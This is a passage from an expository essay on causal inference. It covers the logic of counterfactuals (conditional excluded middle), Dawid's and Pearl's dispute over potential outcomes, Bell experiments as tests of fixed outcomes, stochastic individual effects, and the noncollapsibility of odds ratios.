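Williams adds that if any chance of failure made "would" false, hardly any ordinary "would" statement would be true. According to some physical theories, a dropped plate has a tiny chance of flying off sideways, so the statement "if someone dropped the plate, it would fall" would be false. Alan Hájek accepts this sort of conclusion. Most people would rather say that the plate would fall, and that a fair coin tossed a billion times would not land heads every time, despite the minute chance that it would. This objection helps less with Gina, because a "would" statement could be true despite a minute chance of failure and still be false when the chance is 20%, and in medicine the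 chances of failure are often that large.

Bennett defended the argument with a different account of "might", based on what an ideal observer could rule out if they knew every fact up to the moment when Gina swallowed the tablet. Even that observer couldn't know that she would recover, so Bennett concluded that it isn't true that she would have. Williams replies that the argument no longer depends on "might". Bennett has assumed that a statement about what would have happened can be true only if an ideal observer could know it, and this assumption conflicts with conditional excluded middle on its own. Williams also thinks the assumption is false, because even an ideal observer couldn't know that the billion tosses wouldn't all be heads, though it is true that they wouldn't be.

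There is also a positive case for the principle, which Williams develops from work by the linguists Kai von Fintel and Sabine Iatridou. These two sentences seem to mean the same thing:

- No control patient would have recovered with the drug.
- Every control patient would have failed to recover with the drug.

"No patient would have recovered with the drug" means that, for every patient, it is not the case that she would have recovered with it. If this is equivalent to "every patient would have failed to recover with the drug", then "it is not the case that she would have recovered" is equivalent to "she would have failed to recover", and conditional excluded middle follows. Denying conditional excluded middle leads to a problem if, for example, all 50 control patients would have had an 80% chance of recovery with the drug. By Lewis's argument, "she would have recovered" is false of each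 of them, so no control patient would have recovered with the drug. That is surely the wrong thing to say about a drug that works four times in five.

Mandelkern (2018), in *Talking About Worlds*, argues that people's degrees of confidence also support the principle. Someone who knows about Gina's chance will naturally be 80% confident that she would have recovered and 20% confident that she would not have. These add up to 100%, which leaves 0% for the possibility that neither is true. If Lewis were right, this person should be almost certain that both are false.

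### True, but with no fact about which

The conclusion of the argument about Gina is that both statements are false. Stalnaker thought that both were indeterminate, meaning that nothing settles which is true, but that "she would have recovered or she would not have" is still true. Similarly, it may be indeterminate whether a patch of color on the border between red and orange is red. But "it is red or it is not red" is true, because wherever we draw the line between the two colors, the patch will fall on one side of it.

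Lewis and Stalnaker both judged "would" statements by considering the possible worlds most similar to the actual one in which Gina takes the drug. She recovers in some of these worlds and not in others. For Lewis, "she would have recovered" is true only if she recovers in all the most similar worlds, and "she would not have recovered" is true only if she recovers in none of them, so both statements are false. For Stalnaker, a single world is the most similar, and she either recovers in it or doesn't, but it can be indeterminate which world that is. Lewis used the example of the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian. He held that "if they had been compatriots, they would have been Italian" is false, and that "if they had been compatriots, they would not have been Italian" is false too. Stalnaker regarded both statements as indeterminate.

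Williams thinks neither side has a decisive argument about how similarity between worlds should work, so he relies on the evidence about language. Stalnaker's view fits that evidence well, and it lets a statistician keep the principle without believing there is a fact about Gina's outcome under the treatment she didn't take. The proof that random assignment gives an unbiased estimate works however we fill in the missing outcomes in the researcher's table, so it doesn't require a fact about which way is right.

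But the quantity the researcher is estimating becomes indeterminate. Suppose that each of the 50 control patients would have had a 0.6 chance of recovery with the drug. Some number of them would have recovered, but no particular number is the right one. The expected number is 30, and the chance of between 27 and 33 recoveries is only about two in three. Since 20 of these patients recovered without the drug, 27 recoveries would make the average effect on the group 0.14 and 33 would make it 0.26. This range of average effects narrows as the group grows. For one patient like Gina, though, the effect is either 0 or 1 and nothing determines which, so a table of single values is misleading.

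The view that each patient has a definite outcome under the untaken treatment is harder to defend. Two control patients could be exactly alike, each with an 80% chance of cure if treated, and yet one would have been cured and the other not, with nothing about them or their surroundings to explain the difference. *Consequences of conditional excluded middle* defends the principle in its title and derives from it, among other things, that physicalism is false and that no two distinct things can be alike in all their qualities. The paper argues that the principle is valid and that we should therefore accept these conclusions. Many statisticians would probably prefer a model that didn't commit them either way.

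### Dawid's charge of fatalism

Dawid objected to the model in *Causal inference without counterfactuals* (2000), which the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* published with seven comments. He argued that researchers can never observe what would have happened under the other treatment or check their assumptions about it against data, even though their conclusions may be sensitive to those assumptions. He also called the model fatalistic. As Lin summarizes this charge, in a world with real chances there is no single result that a patient would have had under the other treatment, since she might or might not have recovered.

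The charge of fatalism is partly unfair. A fatalist thinks that Gina's fate is the same whatever she does, while in Rubin's model it may depend entirely on whether she takes the drug. The model also does not require a single value of Y_i(1) to be settled in advance. The charge fits better where the model treats a patient's pair of outcomes as a trait, like a blood group, that she has before the trial begins. The proof of unbiasedness does this when it holds each patient's Y_i(1) fixed across all possible random assignments. If a patient's recovery depends on chance events after she takes the drug, holding Y_i(1) fixed is a further assumption.

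Pearl admitted that the pair looks "horridly fatalistic" if we attach it to a person's identity. He attached it instead to every condition that might affect the person's response, including conditions that arise after treatment. (Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, traces the long dispute between Dawid and Pearl to the question of whether such hidden conditions always exist.)

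### Comparing distributions instead

Dawid's alternative has no Y_i(1) or Y_i(0). It has one outcome, Y, and two probability distributions for it: P₁, which applies if someone gives the treatment, and P₀, which applies if someone gives the control. The average effect is the difference between their means,

E₁(Y) − E₀(Y)

where E₁ is the mean under P₁ and E₀ the mean under P₀. In the invented trial this is 0.2, as before. But Rubin's average effect is an average of differences, each within one patient, while Dawid's is a difference between two averages. A patient's response can develop by chance after the treatment, and conditional excluded middle never comes up. The fundamental problem of causal inference disappears as well. Each patient provides one observation from one of the two distributions, and no observation is missing.

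Dawid starts from a decision. Suppose Iris has the same illness as the patients in the trial and is deciding whether to take the drug. If she regards her own case as interchangeable with theirs, she can give herself a 0.6 chance of recovery with the drug and a 0.4 chance without it. Suppose she values recovery at 10 points and counts the drug's side effects as a loss of 1. Taking the drug is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 points on average, and going without is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If she counted the side effects as a loss of more than 2 points, she should not. She can make this decision without knowing what would have happened to Gina under the treatment Gina didn't receive.

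The method also covers records of patients who chose their own treatment. *Comment on: "Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality"* (Shpitser, 2022), which responds to Dawid's later work, describes the method's tools as graphs, interventions and "regime indicators". A regime indicator is a variable that records whether someone assigned the drug, someone assigned the control, or nobody intervened. If the drug's takers recover at the same rate whether they were assigned it or chose it, and the same goes for the control, the analyst can use ordinary medical records as if they came from a trial. If sicker patients tend to choose the drug, the rates will differ, and the analyst has to compare patients who were equally sick beforehand. Rubin's model requires much the same judgment, so Dawid's method doesn't make observational studies any easier, but it states the assumption in terms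 of frequencies that an experiment could check.

Researchers who adopt Dawid's method can still estimate average effects, effects on groups defined before treatment (such as women over 60) and the consequences of a policy. They give up the individual effect and the response types. Different mixes of types can produce the same two recovery rates, and the method doesn't distinguish between such mixes. Dawid would consider this an advantage, because he endorsed a rule he named Jeffreys's law, by which models that we can't tell apart by any observation should lead to the same inferences.

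Giving up response types also makes it harder to answer questions about what caused a past outcome, which courts and patients often ask. Dawid distinguished "I have a headache. Will it help if I take aspirin?" from "My headache has gone. Is it because I took aspirin?" The first question needs only the distributions of outcomes with and without aspirin, while the second depends on what would have happened to this person without the tablet. Dawid accepted that the second question is legitimate and that counterfactuals bear on it, but thought that unambiguous answers would generally need an essentially deterministic theory.

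Pearl thought the loss was far too great. He compared Dawid's restriction to banning division from arithmetic so that nobody can divide by zero. He would let researchers use any theory they like, as long as data can answer the question they finally ask. He observed that statisticians could have found the main results of the previous two decades of causal inference without counterfactuals, but did not. That is a good reason to keep reasoning with potential outcomes but a weaker reason to believe in them, since a fiction can also be a productive tool, and Pearl himself compared them to imaginary numbers.

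### Keeping the counterfactuals and conceding the chance

In a comment after Pearl's, the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland criticized Dawid for concentrating on randomized experiments in which everyone complies. They argued that his approach might be adequate there, but that researchers cannot avoid counterfactuals "or their logical equivalents" in observational studies or in experiments where patients ignore their assignments. As Lin notes, they agreed with Dawid that assuming a single definite outcome is a problem. Their solution, which they had already used in 1989, was to replace the definite outcome a patient would have had with a probability of that outcome.

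Replacing fixed potential outcomes with chances avoids Lewis's argument, because "If Gina had taken the drug, she would have had an 80% chance of recovery" is a premise of that argument. The replacement still requires a principle similar to conditional excluded middle, that Gina's chance would have been either 80% or some other single value. This is easier to believe than the original principle, at least if her condition and an exact description of the treatment together fix the chance. But Dawid's complaint about evidence applies equally to chances, because nobody can observe Gina's chance of recovery on a drug she didn't take.

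The two sides have since moved closer. Robins and the statistician Thomas Richardson developed a causal diagram called a single-world intervention graph, which shows potential outcomes under one intervention at a time, so its users don't have to assume anything about how a patient's outcomes under different treatments are related. Dawid (2024) compares their approach with his own in *Potential outcomes and decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*.

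### Whether causal inference needs the principle

Lin suggests that defenders of conditional excluded middle have overlooked a promising argument. The philosophers W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam argued that we should believe in certain mathematical objects because our best scientific theories can't do without them. Lin argues that someone could similarly defend conditional excluded middle because our best theory of causal inference seems to need it. That theory has been very successful, and Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens shared half of the 2021 Nobel Prize in Economics for work that rests on it.

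Their best-known theorem is about studies in which some people don't take the treatment assigned to them. Angrist used the Vietnam draft lottery to study how military service affected earnings, and some men served although the lottery hadn't called them up. The theorem's usual proof presupposes that each of these men either would also have served if called, which makes him an "always-taker", or would not have, which makes him a "defier". The theorem assumes that there are no defiers, so all of these men are always-takers, and a researcher can work out how common always-takers are by counting them. If neither statement were true of some volunteer, he would belong to no group and the count would be wrong. Lin finds the same presupposition in every existing proof of the theorem.

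Lin then argues against this case. Suppose that Nature deals Gina a whole deck for "if you take the treatment", in which 80% of the cards read "cured". If she takes the drug, Nature shuffles the deck and turns over one card. If she doesn't, Nature turns over no card, and there is no fact about which one it would have been. Decks can also replace the cards that determine whether people take the treatment they are assigned. Lin proves, without using conditional excluded middle, that in this version the standard calculation, applied to the same data, estimates a weighted average of individual effects. Economists who thought they were using the principle can therefore keep their methods and numbers and reinterpret what the numbers measure. Lin compares this to the philosopher Hartry Field's reformulation of Newtonian mechanics without real numbers, which Field intended as an answer to Quine and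 Putnam.

The reply is convincing for this application, though one theorem can't show that every successful use of the Rubin model could be reworked in the same way. Even without the theorem, the indispensability argument would be a weak reason to believe in fixed values. To sort the volunteers, the proof needs only the statement that each of them either would have served or would not have, and on Stalnaker's view that can be true even if nothing settles which. Scientists also rely on many assumptions they don't believe, such as frictionless surfaces, and a statistician may treat potential outcomes as fixed in the same way.

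Lin sympathizes with Lewis but acknowledges a possible reply. His version uses a causal Bayes net, a diagram of causes and effects in which each variable has a probability given its direct causes, and a defender of conditional excluded middle could try to show that such diagrams presuppose the principle after all. If the principle turns out to be dispensable and health and social scientists can be persuaded to abandon it, Lin thinks this would be an example of what Quine predicted, a revision of logic prompted by science.

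## Bell experiments as a test of fixed potential outcomes

In 1964 the physicist John Bell described a situation in which fixed potential outcomes, together with two other assumptions, limit what an experimenter can observe. Quantum theory predicts results beyond this limit, and experimenters have since obtained them. Dawid objected that nobody can check an assumption about outcomes that nobody observes. He is right for one patient and one treatment, but experimenters can test Bell's three assumptions together.

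### The experiment and its limit

The experiment uses two stations, A and B, that are far apart. Each has a box with a switch that can be set to 0 or 1 and a display that shows +1 or −1. In each trial, a source sends one particle to each box, random devices set the two switches, and each box displays its result. After many trials, the experimenter calculates how often the two results agreed under each of the four combinations of settings.

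In Rubin's terms, the unit is a pair of particles and the treatment is a combination of settings. Suppose that the results are fixed potential outcomes and that the setting at one station does not affect the result at the other, which is the no-interference part of SUTVA. Each pair then has just four values, A(0), A(1), B(0) and B(1), where A(0) is the result that station A would display with setting 0. A trial reveals one A value and one B value. For any pair of particles, consider the quantity

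s = A(0)[B(0) + B(1)] + A(1)[B(0) − B(1)]

If B(0) and B(1) are equal, the second bracket is 0 and the first is 2 or −2. If they are opposite, the first bracket is 0 and the second is 2 or −2. Since A(0) and A(1) are each 1 or −1, s is always 2 or −2. Multiplying out the brackets and averaging over all pairs gives

S = mean of A(0)B(0) + mean of A(0)B(1) + mean of A(1)B(0) − mean of A(1)B(1)

which must lie between −2 and 2. Physicists call this the CHSH inequality, after the initials of the four who published it in 1969.

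The limit of 2 on S can also be explained without algebra. S would reach 4 if the two results always agreed under the first three combinations of settings and always differed when both settings were 1. No pair can satisfy all four conditions, because if A(0) equals both B(0) and B(1), and A(1) equals B(0), then A(1) also equals B(1). Each pair can satisfy at most three, so with equal numbers of trials at each combination, the results can fit the pattern in at most 75% of trials, apart from sampling error. A 75% fit corresponds to S = 2.

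Each trial reveals only one of the four products, but random settings solve this problem as random assignment does in a clinical trial. Gill (2012), in *Statistics, Causality and Bell's Theorem*, imagines a spreadsheet with a row for each of N trials and a column for each of the four values. In every row, coin tosses determine which A value and which B value are observed. Whatever numbers the spreadsheet contains, the probability that the observed S exceeds 2 + η is at most 8e^(−N(η/16)²). As with Neyman's urns, all the probability comes from the experimenter's random choices.

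### What the experiments found

Physicists can prepare two particles in a joint state called an entangled state. For such particles and well-chosen settings, quantum theory predicts that the results will fit the pattern in about 85% of trials. S is then 2√2, or about 2.83, the highest value that quantum theory allows.

An experiment in Innsbruck in 1998 found S = 2.73 in about 15,000 trials. By Gill's formula, the chance of this result is less than one in a trillion if the three assumptions hold. But only about one in 20 particles detected at each station had a detected partner at the other. Gill describes how particles with fixed outcomes could then produce any correlation. Suppose each pair carries instructions for one combination of settings, and a particle goes undetected whenever its box has a different setting. The detected pairs are then a misleading sample, like the patients who remain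 in a trial after many others have dropped out. Physicists call this the detection loophole. A separate locality loophole arises if a signal has time to carry the setting at one station to the other.

Hensen, Bernien and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins*, closed both loopholes in one experiment. Two stations 1,280 meters apart on a university campus in Delft each held a single electron in a diamond. Light takes 4.27 microseconds to cover that distance. Choosing a setting took at most 0.48 microseconds and reading the result took 3.7, so each station finished before information about the other's setting could reach it. A third station between them signaled when the two electrons had become entangled, and the researchers counted every trial that followed such a signal, so no results were missing.

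The signals came only a few times an hour, and the team collected 245 trials in 220 hours. The results fitted the pattern in 196 trials (80%), and S was 2.42 with a standard error of 0.20. If the three assumptions held, the probability of a violation at least this large would be no more than 0.039, even if the boxes' behavior could depend on the results of earlier trials. This is fairly weak evidence for such a large conclusion.

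Much stronger evidence followed within months. Gill, Helland and Jongejan (2026), in *Three ways to find comfort with the Bell proof*, give the corresponding probabilities as 3.74 × 10⁻³¹ for an experiment in Vienna and 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ for one in Boulder, Colorado. Both used photons and tested a closely related inequality that tolerates more lost particles. A Munich experiment published in 2017 reported 2.57 × 10⁻⁹, but Gill later recalculated it as 7%. Alain Aspect, John Clauser and Anton Zeilinger, who pioneered these experiments, shared the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics.

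### Three assumptions that cannot all be true

The experiments refute the combination of three assumptions:

- Each pair of particles has one definite result for each setting. Physicists call this realism or counterfactual definiteness, and in Rubin's model it is the assumption of fixed potential outcomes.
- The setting at one station does not influence the result at the other. Physicists call this locality, and statisticians call it no interference.
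- The settings are independent of the particles' potential outcomes, as random assignment is meant to ensure.

The data do not show which assumption is false. The argument also assumes that each measurement has only one result, which the many-worlds interpretation of quantum theory denies.

*A proof of Bell's inequality in quantum mechanics using causal interactions* (Robins, VanderWeele and Gill, 2012) reaches a similar conclusion with a method for detecting interactions between two causes. In this version of the experiment, each station measures its particle at one of three angles, 0, 1 or 2. When both stations use the same angle, the results always differ. Einstein explained this by supposing that the particles carry opposite results from their common source. That explanation works when the angles are the same but fails when they are different.

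Let M(a, b) be 1 if the results agree when A uses angle a and B uses angle b, and 0 if they differ. Suppose that for some pair M(0, 0), M(0, 2) and M(1, 0) are all 0, while M(1, 2) is 1. This is impossible without interference. B(0) and B(2) must both be the opposite of A(0), so they are equal. A(1) must be the opposite of B(0), and therefore of B(2), which contradicts M(1, 2) = 1.

If outcomes are fixed, any pair whose results would agree under (1, 2) but under none of the other three combinations involves interference. Such pairs must exist if the results agree more often under (1, 2) than under the other three combinations added together. When angles 1 and 2 are 120 degrees apart and angle 0 is midway between them, quantum theory predicts agreement in 75% of trials under (1, 2), 25% under (0, 2), 25% under (1, 0) and none under (0, 0). The first figure exceeds the sum of the others by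 25 percentage points, so with fixed outcomes the setting at one station must affect the result at the other for at least a quarter of the pairs.

### Local chances obey the same limit

Replacing the fixed outcomes with chances does not remove the conflict with the experimental results if each particle has its own chance of each result, unaffected by anything that happens at the other station.

Let α(a) be the average result that one particle would give at station A with setting a, so that an 85% chance of +1 makes α(a) equal to 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7. Let β(b) be the same for its partner at station B. If the two results are independent once these chances are given, the average of their product is α(a)β(b), and the average of s for this pair is

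α(0)[β(0) + β(1)] + α(1)[β(0) − β(1)]

Both α values lie between −1 and 1, so the absolute value of this expression is at most |β(0) + β(1)| + |β(0) − β(1)|. That sum equals twice the larger of |β(0)| and |β(1)|, so it cannot exceed 2. Chance acting separately at each site makes it harder for the distant results to match. For instance, if all four averages are 0.7, the expression is 0.98, whereas four fixed results of +1 give 2.

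There is also a more general reason. Like the patients with hidden numbers, each particle can have a hidden number that determines its result under each setting. The local chances then become local fixed outcomes with exactly the same predictions, so the limit for fixed outcomes applies to them as well. The philosopher Arthur Fine drew attention to this equivalence in 1982. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bell’s Theorem*, he showed that the following conditions stand or fall together:

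- A model with local fixed outcomes fits the experiment.
- A model with local chances fits it.
- A single joint distribution of A(0), A(1), B(0) and B(1) reproduces all the observed frequencies.
- The Bell inequalities hold.

This experiment has eight such inequalities, which come from moving the minus sign in S to each of the four terms and taking the upper and lower limits. *Two Proofs of Fine's Theorem* (Halliwell, 2014) gives two short proofs that the eight together are sufficient for a joint distribution to exist. *A Note on Bell's Theorem Logical Consistency* (2020) points out that Fine's theorem does not refute Bell's, although some writers have taken it to do so.

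Robins and colleagues likewise consider giving each particle a chance p(a, b) of a particular result, which might depend on both settings. They say that their proof also rules out chances that depend only on the particle's own setting. This is correct if the two results are independent random draws, but in quantum theory they are not. Each box has a one-half chance of displaying +1, whatever the two settings are. Under settings (0, 0), both boxes display +1 in about 43% of trials and both display −1 in another 43%, while independent draws would give 25% each. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bell's Theorem* (2004), "parameter independence" holds and "outcome independence" fails.

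Stochastic potential outcomes can therefore describe the experiment if the unit is the pair of particles. The pair has a chance of each joint result under each combination of settings, but separate chances for each particle don't determine these joint chances.

### What to give up

Someone who wants to keep fixed outcomes can give up locality. In a theory that David Bohm published in 1952, the settings at both stations and hidden facts about the particles together determine every result. Wiseman (2014), in *The Two Bell's Theorems of John Bell*, explains that people can't use this dependence to send messages between the stations, because nobody can know the hidden facts precisely enough. Gill thought in 2012 that giving up locality was too much to accept, since it requires instantaneous influences across any distance that can never be observed. He preferred to give up fixed outcomes and treat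 quantum randomness as a basic feature of the world.

Because of Fine's theorem, however, we must not only give up fixed outcomes but also accept that two distant results can be correlated even though neither affects the other and nothing in their shared past fully explains the correlation. Bell later called the principle that rules this out local causality. By 2026 Gill was calling the choice between locality and realism "a false dichotomy" and saying that classical local causality had to be given up. Wiseman traces much of the disagreement to Bell himself, who proved in 1964 that quantum mechanics conflicts with locality and determinism together, and in 1976 that it conflicts with local causality alone. Only the 1964 theorem leaves a choice about which assumption to give up.

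Stalnaker's view, that the unused setting has a result but nothing determines which one, does not avoid the problem either. However we fill in the missing entries of Gill's spreadsheet, S for the completed table is at most 2. The uncovered entries can then give an S well above 2 only if they are an unrepresentative sample, which is extremely unlikely in a large experiment unless the missing entries depend on the coin tosses.

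Such dependence would violate the assumption that the settings are independent of the potential outcomes. Hensen and colleagues acknowledge that no experiment can rule this out, because nobody can prove when and where a random setting came into existence. But the same suspicion would undermine every clinical trial, since a lottery might happen to pick the patients who were going to recover anyway. Gill thinks that abandoning this assumption would mean abandoning science.

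Physicists who give up fixed potential outcomes can still ask what would have happened under a different setting. Banerjee, Laverick and Wiseman (2026), in *Counterfactual quantum measurements*, answer with probabilities, holding fixed every event that the changed setting could not have influenced. Suppose station A used setting 0, and station B used setting 0 and displayed +1. Their method keeps B's result at +1 and gives a probability of about 85% that A would have displayed +1 if it had used setting 1 instead. They call this probability a "supposability", to avoid suggesting that anyone could observe it directly.

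### Patients are not entangled particles

Bell experiments refute the general claim that every unit has one fixed outcome under each treatment, unless we allow faster-than-light influences or give up the assumption that the measurement settings are independent of the particles' prior state. This matters to philosophers who defend the claim as a principle of logic, but much less to a researcher analyzing a clinical trial.

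No result of the invented trial could conflict with fixed outcomes, and even a study of pairs of patients would be unlikely to exceed Bell's limit. To exceed it, Hensen and colleagues needed diamonds cooled to four degrees above absolute zero, and only about six in a billion of their attempts to entangle the electrons succeeded. Even if Ada's recovery depends on a radioactive atom in her own body, her chance of recovery is local, and a model with fixed outcomes can reproduce it exactly. Gill therefore regards realism as a property that emerges "in the familiar realm of daily life" rather than a basic principle of physics.

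Inequalities like Bell's are also useful outside physics, where they can test a study's causal assumptions. Pearl derived one in 1995 for studies such as Angrist's draft lottery, and *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) calls it "the *causal Bell inequality*". It must hold if the lottery affects earnings only through military service and is independent of the unrecorded causes of service and earnings. If the men's records violated it, an economist would suspect that the lottery had affected earnings in some other way, for instance because men stayed in college to avoid the draft. That explanation would be far more likely than the men lacking definite potential outcomes.

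## Individual outcomes as probabilities

The stochastic version of Rubin's model replaces each patient's two fixed potential outcomes with two probabilities. Patient i recovers with probability p_i(1) if given the drug and p_i(0) if not. A lottery, a doctor or the patient determines the treatment, and the outcome is then drawn at random with the corresponding probability. No outcome is drawn for the treatment the patient doesn't get.

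In Lin's decks of cards, a patient's chance of being cured is the share of cards in the deck that read "cured". In Lin's example, a patient has three cards in each deck. Two cards in the "if you take the treatment" deck read "cured", and one in the "if you don't" deck does, so the patient's chances are 2/3 with treatment and 1/3 without it. If every deck has only one card, every p_i(t) is 0 or 1, which is the fixed model.

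In the stochastic model, consistency means that the recorded outcome is a random draw from the patient's outcome distribution under the treatment received. We therefore learn less about each person from the records than we do in the fixed model. If Ada recovers with the drug, her Y_i(1) is 1 under the fixed model, and only her Y_i(0) is unknown. Under the stochastic model, we learn only that her p_i(1) isn't zero, so the values of both her probabilities remain unknown.

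The individual effect is now p_i(1) − p_i(0), which is 1/3 for Lin's patient. It can take any value from −1 to 1, whereas with fixed yes/no outcomes it had to be −1, 0 or 1. For an outcome on a scale, such as blood pressure, the individual effect is the difference between the patient's average outcomes under the two treatments. This definition ignores changes in variability, so a drug that kept a patient's average blood pressure the same but doubled the swings around it would have an individual effect of zero. Yes/no outcomes don't have this problem, because the chance of recovery determines the outcome's whole distribution.

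The average effect is still the mean of the individual effects:

(1/N) Σ [p_i(1) − p_i(0)] = (1/N) Σ p_i(1) − (1/N) Σ p_i(0)

In the invented trial the average effect is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, as before. Someone who believes in fixed outcomes can imagine that each patient's pair of outcomes has already been drawn from the two decks. Averaged over all the pairs that could have been drawn, a patient's fixed effect is p_i(1) − p_i(0), whether or not the two draws are independent. The fixed and stochastic average effects therefore differ only by chance variation in the draws, which hardly matters in a large group.

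### One result, many kinds of patient

If the drug raises the recovery rate from 40% to 60%, it is tempting to conclude that it helps 20 patients in every 100. That is one possibility among many. Each of these sets of 100 patients would produce the same two recovery rates:

| Possibility | Patients | p_i(0) | p_i(1) | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is alike | 100 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
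| The drug works on half | 50 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| | 50 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Fixed outcomes, nobody harmed | 20 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| | 40 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed outcomes, as many harmed as possible | 60 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| | 40 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

With fixed outcomes, the drug could help between 20 and 60 of the patients, and it would harm 20 fewer than it helps. Patients must then differ in how they respond, because nobody can have a fixed individual effect of 0.2. With stochastic outcomes, all 100 patients could have the same outcome probabilities.

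Gelman had trouble reconciling these two pictures in 2021 and wrote about it on his blog. A doctor was planning a trial of an experimental coronavirus treatment and hoped to raise survival by 25 percentage points. Gelman sorted the patients into the four response types. Assuming the treatment killed nobody, he concluded that its effect was the share of patients it would save, so the doctor should recruit as many of those patients as possible.

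Andrew Vickers of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center thought that Gelman was ignoring chance. He imagined a game in which everyone tosses two coins and an executioner kills anyone who gets a head. The "treatment" takes away one coin, which raises the chance of survival from 25% to 50%. It helps every player equally instead of saving a particular group. Vickers added that nobody sorts people into six types by the number they would roll if handed a die.

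Gelman at first replied that the types still exist in the coin game, but a player's type is random and unpredictable. He then conceded the point. His original model was mathematically valid, but he wanted a model's hidden characteristics to carry over from one occasion to the next, and a type that depends on a future toss won't.

He also gave a basketball example. Suppose some coaching raises a player's chance of scoring from 0.3 to 0.4. If we give a single shot two fixed outcomes, one with coaching and one without, and draw them independently, there is a 28% chance that coaching turns a miss into a basket, an 18% chance that it turns a basket into a miss, and a 54% chance that it makes no difference. Over many shots, the average effect is about 0.1, so the effect of coaching on this player would depend on how many shots the experimenter asked for. If we instead define the effect as the difference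 between the two chances, it is 0.1 however many shots the player takes.

The disagreement affects research because if a treatment saves certain patients and does nothing for others, it is worth looking for a blood test that tells them apart. Vickers accepted that some treatments are like this. An antibiotic works only if the microbe is sensitive to it, and a targeted cancer drug works only if the tumor has the target. But chemotherapy after surgery is more like taking away a coin. It kills stray cancer cells, any one of which might by chance have mutated and spread, so no test could identify in advance the patients it will save.

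Gelman thought the coronavirus treatment probably lay somewhere in between. More measurements before treatment could help show where, because they can be informative about lasting differences between patients but not about pure chance.

### Risk ratios and odds ratios

Vickers preferred to think of many treatments as reducing each person's risk by roughly the same proportion. Suppose the risk of a heart attack or stroke is 2% at a blood pressure of 140, 4% at 150 and 8% at 160. A drug that lowers blood pressure by 10 then halves the risk of someone who starts at 150 and of someone who starts at 160. The first person's risk falls by two percentage points and the second's by four. The individual risk ratio, which is the risk with treatment divided by the risk without it, is 0.5 for both.

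In the fixed model, ratios can describe groups but hardly ever a single person. Nobody can have a risk ratio of 0.5, because a person's outcome with treatment divided by their outcome without it is 1/1, 0/1 or a division by zero. The odds ratio works even less well for one person. The odds of an event are its chance divided by the chance that it doesn't happen, so someone who is certain to recover has odds of 1/0.

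Sander Greenland was among the first to compare such measures by starting from individual probabilities. *Interpretation and choice of effect measures in epidemiologic analyses* (Greenland, 1987) used them to examine which measure epidemiologists should report. Once ratios are defined for individuals, we can compare them with the ratio for the whole population, and the result for the odds ratio is surprising.

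Take two patients, Kim and Leo, whose chances of recovery without the drug are 0.1 and 0.5. Suppose that the drug multiplies each patient's odds by 4. Kim's odds rise from 1/9 to 4/9, which is a chance of 4/13, or about 0.31. Leo's odds rise from 1 to 4, a chance of 0.8. Now imagine a population in which half the people are like Kim and half are like Leo:

| | Chance without the drug | Chance with the drug | Difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
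|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 3.1 | 4 |
| Leo | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Population | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 1.8 | 2.9 |

The drug multiplies everybody's odds by 4, but the population's odds rise from 0.30/0.70 to about 0.55/0.45, a ratio of 2.9. No sampling error is involved, and the two kinds of patient are equally common with and without the drug.

Statisticians call the odds ratio noncollapsible. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) collects several informal definitions of collapsibility. By one, a measure is collapsible if an effect that is the same in every subgroup is also the effect in the whole population. Another requires only that the population's effect be some weighted average of the subgroups' effects. The odds ratio fails both, because it can be 4 in each of two subgroups but not in the whole population, and every weighted average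 of 4 and 4 is 4.

The other two measures pass the weighted-average test. The population's difference of 0.25 is the plain average of Kim's and Leo's. For the risk ratio, the weights are the patients' chances without the drug, so that Leo counts five times as much as Kim:

(0.1 × 3.08 + 0.5 × 1.6) / (0.1 + 0.5) = 1.85

*On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework* (Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki, 2016) gives weights of this kind for the risk difference and the risk ratio, and proves that no such general weights exist for the odds ratio.

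Another option is to average differently. *The role of the geometric mean in case-control studies* (2022) shows that the odds ratio is collapsible if we use geometric means, which multiply values and take a root instead of adding and dividing. The geometric mean of Kim's and Leo's odds is 1/3 without the drug and 4/3 with it. The ratio is 4, which matches the drug's effect on each person's odds. But a health service that wants to know how many more people will recover still needs the ordinary average probabilities, 30% and 55%.

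Noncollapsibility is easy to mistake for confounding, since in both cases the effect in the whole group differs from the effect within its parts. Greenland, Robins and Pearl emphasized the distinction in 1999. Confounding is an error in a comparison, and random assignment deals with it, but the gap between 4 and 2.9 would remain even in a perfect trial of a million people.

The gap can also be very large. In an example from *Making apples from oranges*, treatment multiplies every patient's odds of the outcome by 10, but patients range from almost certain to have the outcome to almost certain not to. Across all patients, the chance of the outcome rises only from 50% to about 61.5%, an odds ratio of 1.6. Both ratios are correct, since 10 is the effect on each patient's odds and 1.6 is the effect on the odds for the whole group.

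In the invented trial, the odds ratio is (0.6/0.4) / (0.4/0.6) = 2.25. If all patients have the same chances, 2.25 is also the odds ratio for each of them. If their chances without the drug differ, and the drug multiplies everyone's odds by the same number, that number must be larger than 2.25. How much larger depends on differences between patients that the researcher may not have recorded.

This complicates a claim that many statisticians find attractive, that a treatment's odds ratio is usually about the same for everyone. The biostatistician Frank Harrell has called the constancy of odds ratios across types of patient in published trials "impressive". Greenland objects that trials are rarely large enough to detect realistic variation, so finding no significant difference between subgroups is weak evidence that there isn't one. Even if the odds ratio were identical in every subgroup, the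 individuals in them might not share it, because each subgroup may include people who differ as Kim and Leo do.

### What the chance is conditional on

To define a chance, we have to specify what stays the same while the outcome varies, and this differs among the main versions of the stochastic model.

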